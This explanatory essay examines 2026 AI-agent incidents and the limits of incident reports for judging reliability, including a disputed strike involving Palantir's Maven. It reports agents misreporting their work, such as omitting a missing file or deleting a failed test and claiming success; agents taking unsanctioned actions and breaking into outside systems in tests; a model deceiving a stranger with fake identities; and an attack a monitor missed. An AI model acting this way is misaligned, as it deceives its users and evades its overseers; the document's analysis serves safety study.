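Anthropic and AISI could study these attacks because they had complete logs. A user usually has only the agent's own account of its work, which may leave out the problem.

In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks and scored about the same on most other alignment tests. But in two tests, the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex, its programming agent, substantially reduce these omissions.

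Nobody was harmed in these tests, but the same behaviour could be dangerous in a hospital. Suppose an agent writing a discharge letter can't open the patient's allergy record. If it reports this, somebody can look up the allergies, but if it leaves them out and presents the letter as complete, the doctor may assume the patient has none. A count of improper actions would not include this error, because the agent has broken no rule about patients' data or prescriptions.

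Omissions and false claims of success also occur in real use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 sessions with programming agents and found that about 2%, or about 170 sessions, contained a severe misrepresentation of success. In one case, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that the conversion was complete. Hardly any of these cases would have become news. The sessions came from a public collection and from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works, so the rate may differ elsewhere.

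### A strike whose cause is disputed

AI's role in the deadliest of these incidents is still unclear. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began in February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

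Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly used Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, 2026).

Each reported cause would mean something different for reliability. If the intelligence wrongly described the school as a military site, even a perfect system could have passed the error on. If officers approved targets without checking them, supervision failed. If the software chose the target despite current information that it was a school, the AI failed. Until an investigation establishes which of these happened, the strike isn't evidence for or against general AI systems.

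### What incidents can and can't establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure is possible. A model with good safety training can create fake identities to deceive a stranger without being asked to, as one run showed in July 2026. Cases also give researchers something specific to test for. Anthropic describes its case studies as concrete examples that let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards against them, and AISI did this with its 100 scenarios.

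Incident reports can't establish how often a failure happens. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) in AISI's exercise, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Anthropic also searched roughly 481 million of its own transcripts for incidents like those it had disclosed, and found seven runs, or about one in 69 million. Neither figure is the chance that Claude will attack somebody during ordinary work, because AISI's comes from a difficult hacking exercise with the filters off, and Anthropic's includes enormous numbers of transcripts in which Claude had no internet access.

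Trends are even harder to establish. Suppose agents complete 10 million tasks in one year and 100 million in the next, and the press reports 20 serious failures in the first year and 60 in the second. Reports have tripled, but reported failures per task have fallen by 70%. If the press reported half of all serious failures in the first year and only a tenth in the second, the true number rose from 40 to 600, and the rate per task rose by half.

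The same problem affects the real incidents of 2026. Between 21 July and early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all disclosed that agents had broken into outside systems or targeted outsiders during tests. Newer models may be more likely to do this, or companies may have started to look harder. One of Anthropic's incidents happened in January, but the company missed it in its first search and didn't find it until August. Detection can also depend on the type of failure. One of Anthropic's monitors would have missed Mythos 5's attack in the company's own tests, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

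Incident reports also leave out successes. If an assistant notices a patient's mirrored organs and ranks him as urgent, nobody opens an investigation. A collection of incidents can therefore contain many harmful adaptations and no helpful ones, even if the helpful ones are far more common.

### Rarer and stranger faults

Software companies have engineers on call to repair faults at any hour, and some people want AI agents to respond first. The programmer Boris Tane argues that agents can already do most of this work and should call a person only for something new. In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) expects agents to fix many faults, but he thinks they will eventually meet a complex fault they can't fix, try anyway, and make it worse before any person gets involved.

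Suppose a hospital's computer systems have 990 routine faults and 10 strange ones a year. If AI agents repair all the routine faults, the engineers handle only the strange ones. They will be out of practice, as Bainbridge warned about industrial plants, and will also have to work out what the agents did. The hospital would probably still have far fewer hours of disruption in total, but its worst day of the year could be worse than before. Somebody who looked only at incident reports might conclude that the agents had made everything less reliable.

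Hochstein's scenario is a prediction, but it has a partial precedent in aviation, which he also cites. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at night with unreliable speed readings. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The autopilot handed over control at once, whereas an agent might first attempt several repairs unsuccessfully.

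Tane's plan works only if agents recognise when a fault is beyond them and report it. There is reason to doubt that they will, because GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol failed to mention missing files, which are much easier to recognise than unfamiliar faults. A hospital could instead use ordinary software to limit an agent to two attempted repairs. The software would then block further changes and call an engineer, with a complete list of what the agent had done, even if the agent reported that everything was working.
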